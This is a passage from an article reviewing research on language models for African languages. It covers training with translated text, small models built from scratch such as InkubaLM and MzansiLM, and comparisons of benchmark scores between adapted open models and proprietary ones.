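Buzaaba and colleagues also replaced 40% of the African text with English educational web pages. The model then did slightly better on knowledge questions in African languages (34.3), though it had seen less African text. To find out whether the English or the subject matter helped, they had GPT-4o translate some of the pages into Swahili and trained four small variants:

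| Training text | Knowledge score in Swahili |
|---|---|
| Existing Swahili text | 41.0 |
| 60% existing Swahili, 40% English educational pages | 42.6 |
| 60% existing Swahili, 40% the same pages in Swahili | 46.0 |
| Only the translated pages | 43.8 |

The subject matter seems to have helped most, with a larger effect in Swahili. Machine-translated pages were at least as useful as existing Swahili text, perhaps because so little of that text is educational. But each score comes from a single run on about 500 questions, so the 3.4-point difference between the second and third rows is about 17 questions. Translated text made up about 1% of the mixture in AfriqueLLM, a much smaller share than here, which may be why it added so little to the smaller Gemma there.

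In *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, Velasco and Roque (2025) pretrained Indonesian and Tamil models from scratch on translated text alone. The models had 124 to 774 million parameters. A free translation program produced the text, and its Tamil was very poor, with a BLEU score of 4.6 out of 100.

Without any native text, the models learned little grammar. Velasco and Roque used the same kind of test as Chen and Jumelet, with pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The largest Indonesian model was right 49.7% of the time, no better than guessing. Further pretraining on native text raised its accuracy to 54.5%, below the 57.4% of a model trained only on native text, but on much more of it.

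In Tamil, a model trained on translated text and then on 2.5 billion native tokens scored 72.8%, slightly better than a model trained on 5 billion native tokens alone (70.9%). It also predicted native Tamil text better. So translated text, even when the translation is bad, can make up for some of the native text that a language lacks. It worked less well for detecting toxic comments, which depends on knowing what people find offensive.

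Simplifying the English before translating it made the models worse at predicting native text, probably because simpler English has a smaller vocabulary.

That study still used more native text than most African languages have. The last stage of training the Tamil models used 2.5 billion tokens, about ten times all the Yoruba text that Yu and colleagues collected. As with encoders, the method also requires a passable translation system for the language.

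### Small models built from scratch

Some researchers have pretrained small generative models on African languages from scratch. InkubaLM has 400 million parameters and was trained on isiZulu, isiXhosa, Yoruba, Hausa and Swahili. Lombard, Mawere and colleagues (2026) cite it in *MzansiText and MzansiLM* as matching or beating the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on knowledge and inference tests. In Buzaaba and colleagues' tests, InkubaLM scored 24.8 on knowledge and 33.7 on inference, where guessing gives 25 and 33.3. Llama 3.1 8B scored 30.0 and 34.6. Scores this close to guessing are weak evidence that the small model is as capable as the larger one.

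Lombard and colleagues built MzansiLM, a 125-million-parameter model for all 11 of South Africa's official written languages. UCT News (2026), the University of Cape Town's news service, describes it as probably the first public generative model designed for all of them. Training took about 27 hours on four Nvidia A100 chips. The corpus has 3.8 billion tokens, but 84% of it is Afrikaans and English, and isiNdebele has only 819,000. Capping Afrikaans and English at a quarter each made the results worse, presumably because it meant discarding most of the text.

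MzansiLM is useful after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Trained to turn database entries into isiXhosa sentences, it had a BLEU score of 20.7, ahead of two general multilingual models, mT5-base (16.8) and the 13-billion-parameter Aya (8.9). At classification it is less useful, as these isiXhosa results make clear:

| Task | MzansiLM, fine-tuned | AfriBERTa, fine-tuned | Llama 3.1 70B, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
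| News topics | 78.5 | 87.0 | 68.4 |
| Names | 48.4 | 85.0 | 8.2 |
| Parts of speech | 30.5 | 86.1 | 68.6 |

AfriBERTa is an encoder the same size as MzansiLM, and its pretraining text included no isiXhosa. An encoder reads the words on both sides of the one it is labelling, while MzansiLM generates its labels one token at a time. An encoder is therefore still the better choice for a team with a small budget that wants to find names in text or sort news. On reading comprehension and multiple-choice questions, MzansiLM and nearly all the generative models under 70 billion parameters it was compared with did no better than guessing.

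Lombard and colleagues did not evaluate the model in isiNdebele, Tshivenda or Xitsonga because they found too few comparable tests. Nobody yet knows whether it is useful in these languages, where it has the fewest alternatives.

### Specialised models or general ones

Few tests put the adapted models next to proprietary ones. Yu and colleagues' appendix makes a rough comparison possible with the GPT-4.1 scores in the readiness report, using the same 14 African languages and the same translation measure:

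| Task | Adapted Qwen 3 14B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | 70.5 | 84.4 |
| Topic | 78.0 | 84.8 |
| Inference | 46.3 | 67.5 |
| Reading | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| Knowledge | 48.7 | 60.2 |
| Maths | 38.6 | 59.9 |
| Translation | 38.0 | 47.3 |
| Average | 55.1 | 67.0 |

The adapted model is 12 points behind GPT-4.1. Three of the 14 languages were not in its training text, which lowers its average, but it also had the help of worked examples in every prompt. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer proprietary models are stronger. In *AfrIFact*, GPT-5.2 was well ahead of the open models, including the adapted Qwen. A general proprietary model is the better choice for someone who only wants the best answer in Hausa today and can pay for it.

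General open models are also catching up with older specialised ones. Qwen 3.5 4B, with no adaptation, scored 46.0 on Yu and colleagues' tests, the same as Lugha-Llama, which has twice as many parameters and came out about a year earlier. Developers of specialised models therefore have to rebuild them whenever a better base model appears if they want to keep their advantage. This may be worth doing, since adaptation still added 11 points to Qwen 3.5 4B, but someone has to pay for it each time.

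The case for specialised models depends less on their scores than on where they can run. A hospital that can't send patients' messages abroad, or an office with a poor internet connection, needs a model that runs on its own machines. But Buzaaba and colleagues note that even their 8-billion-parameter model needs too much computing power for most consumer hardware. For translation, *AfriNLLB* (2026) compresses Meta's NLLB into lightweight models for ten languages spoken in Africa, including Wolof and Lingala, by removing parts of the network and storing its parameters less precisely.

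A company that processes millions of messages a month could also save money by running its own model, especially if the messages are in Amharic, which takes many tokens.

Open models also let researchers influence what a model learns. Francois Meyer of the MzansiLM team told The Brief (2026), a Namibian news site, that progress often comes from sharing data and methods, which companies mostly keep closed. *Pula*, an earlier set of open models for Setswana, came with its training data and logs for the same reason. *Pula* (2024) reports that Setswana made up 0.0002% of one of the main multilingual training collections. Anyone who had the text could have added Ewe to AfriqueLLM, as Yu and colleagues did with 18 million tokens, whereas customers of a proprietary model can only wait for the company to improve its Ewe.

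Adaptation is therefore most valuable for languages that general models handle badly but that have at least about ten million tokens of text. Swahili hardly needs it any more, at least with a base model like Gemma 3 12B, and Umbundu doesn't yet have enough text for it to work.
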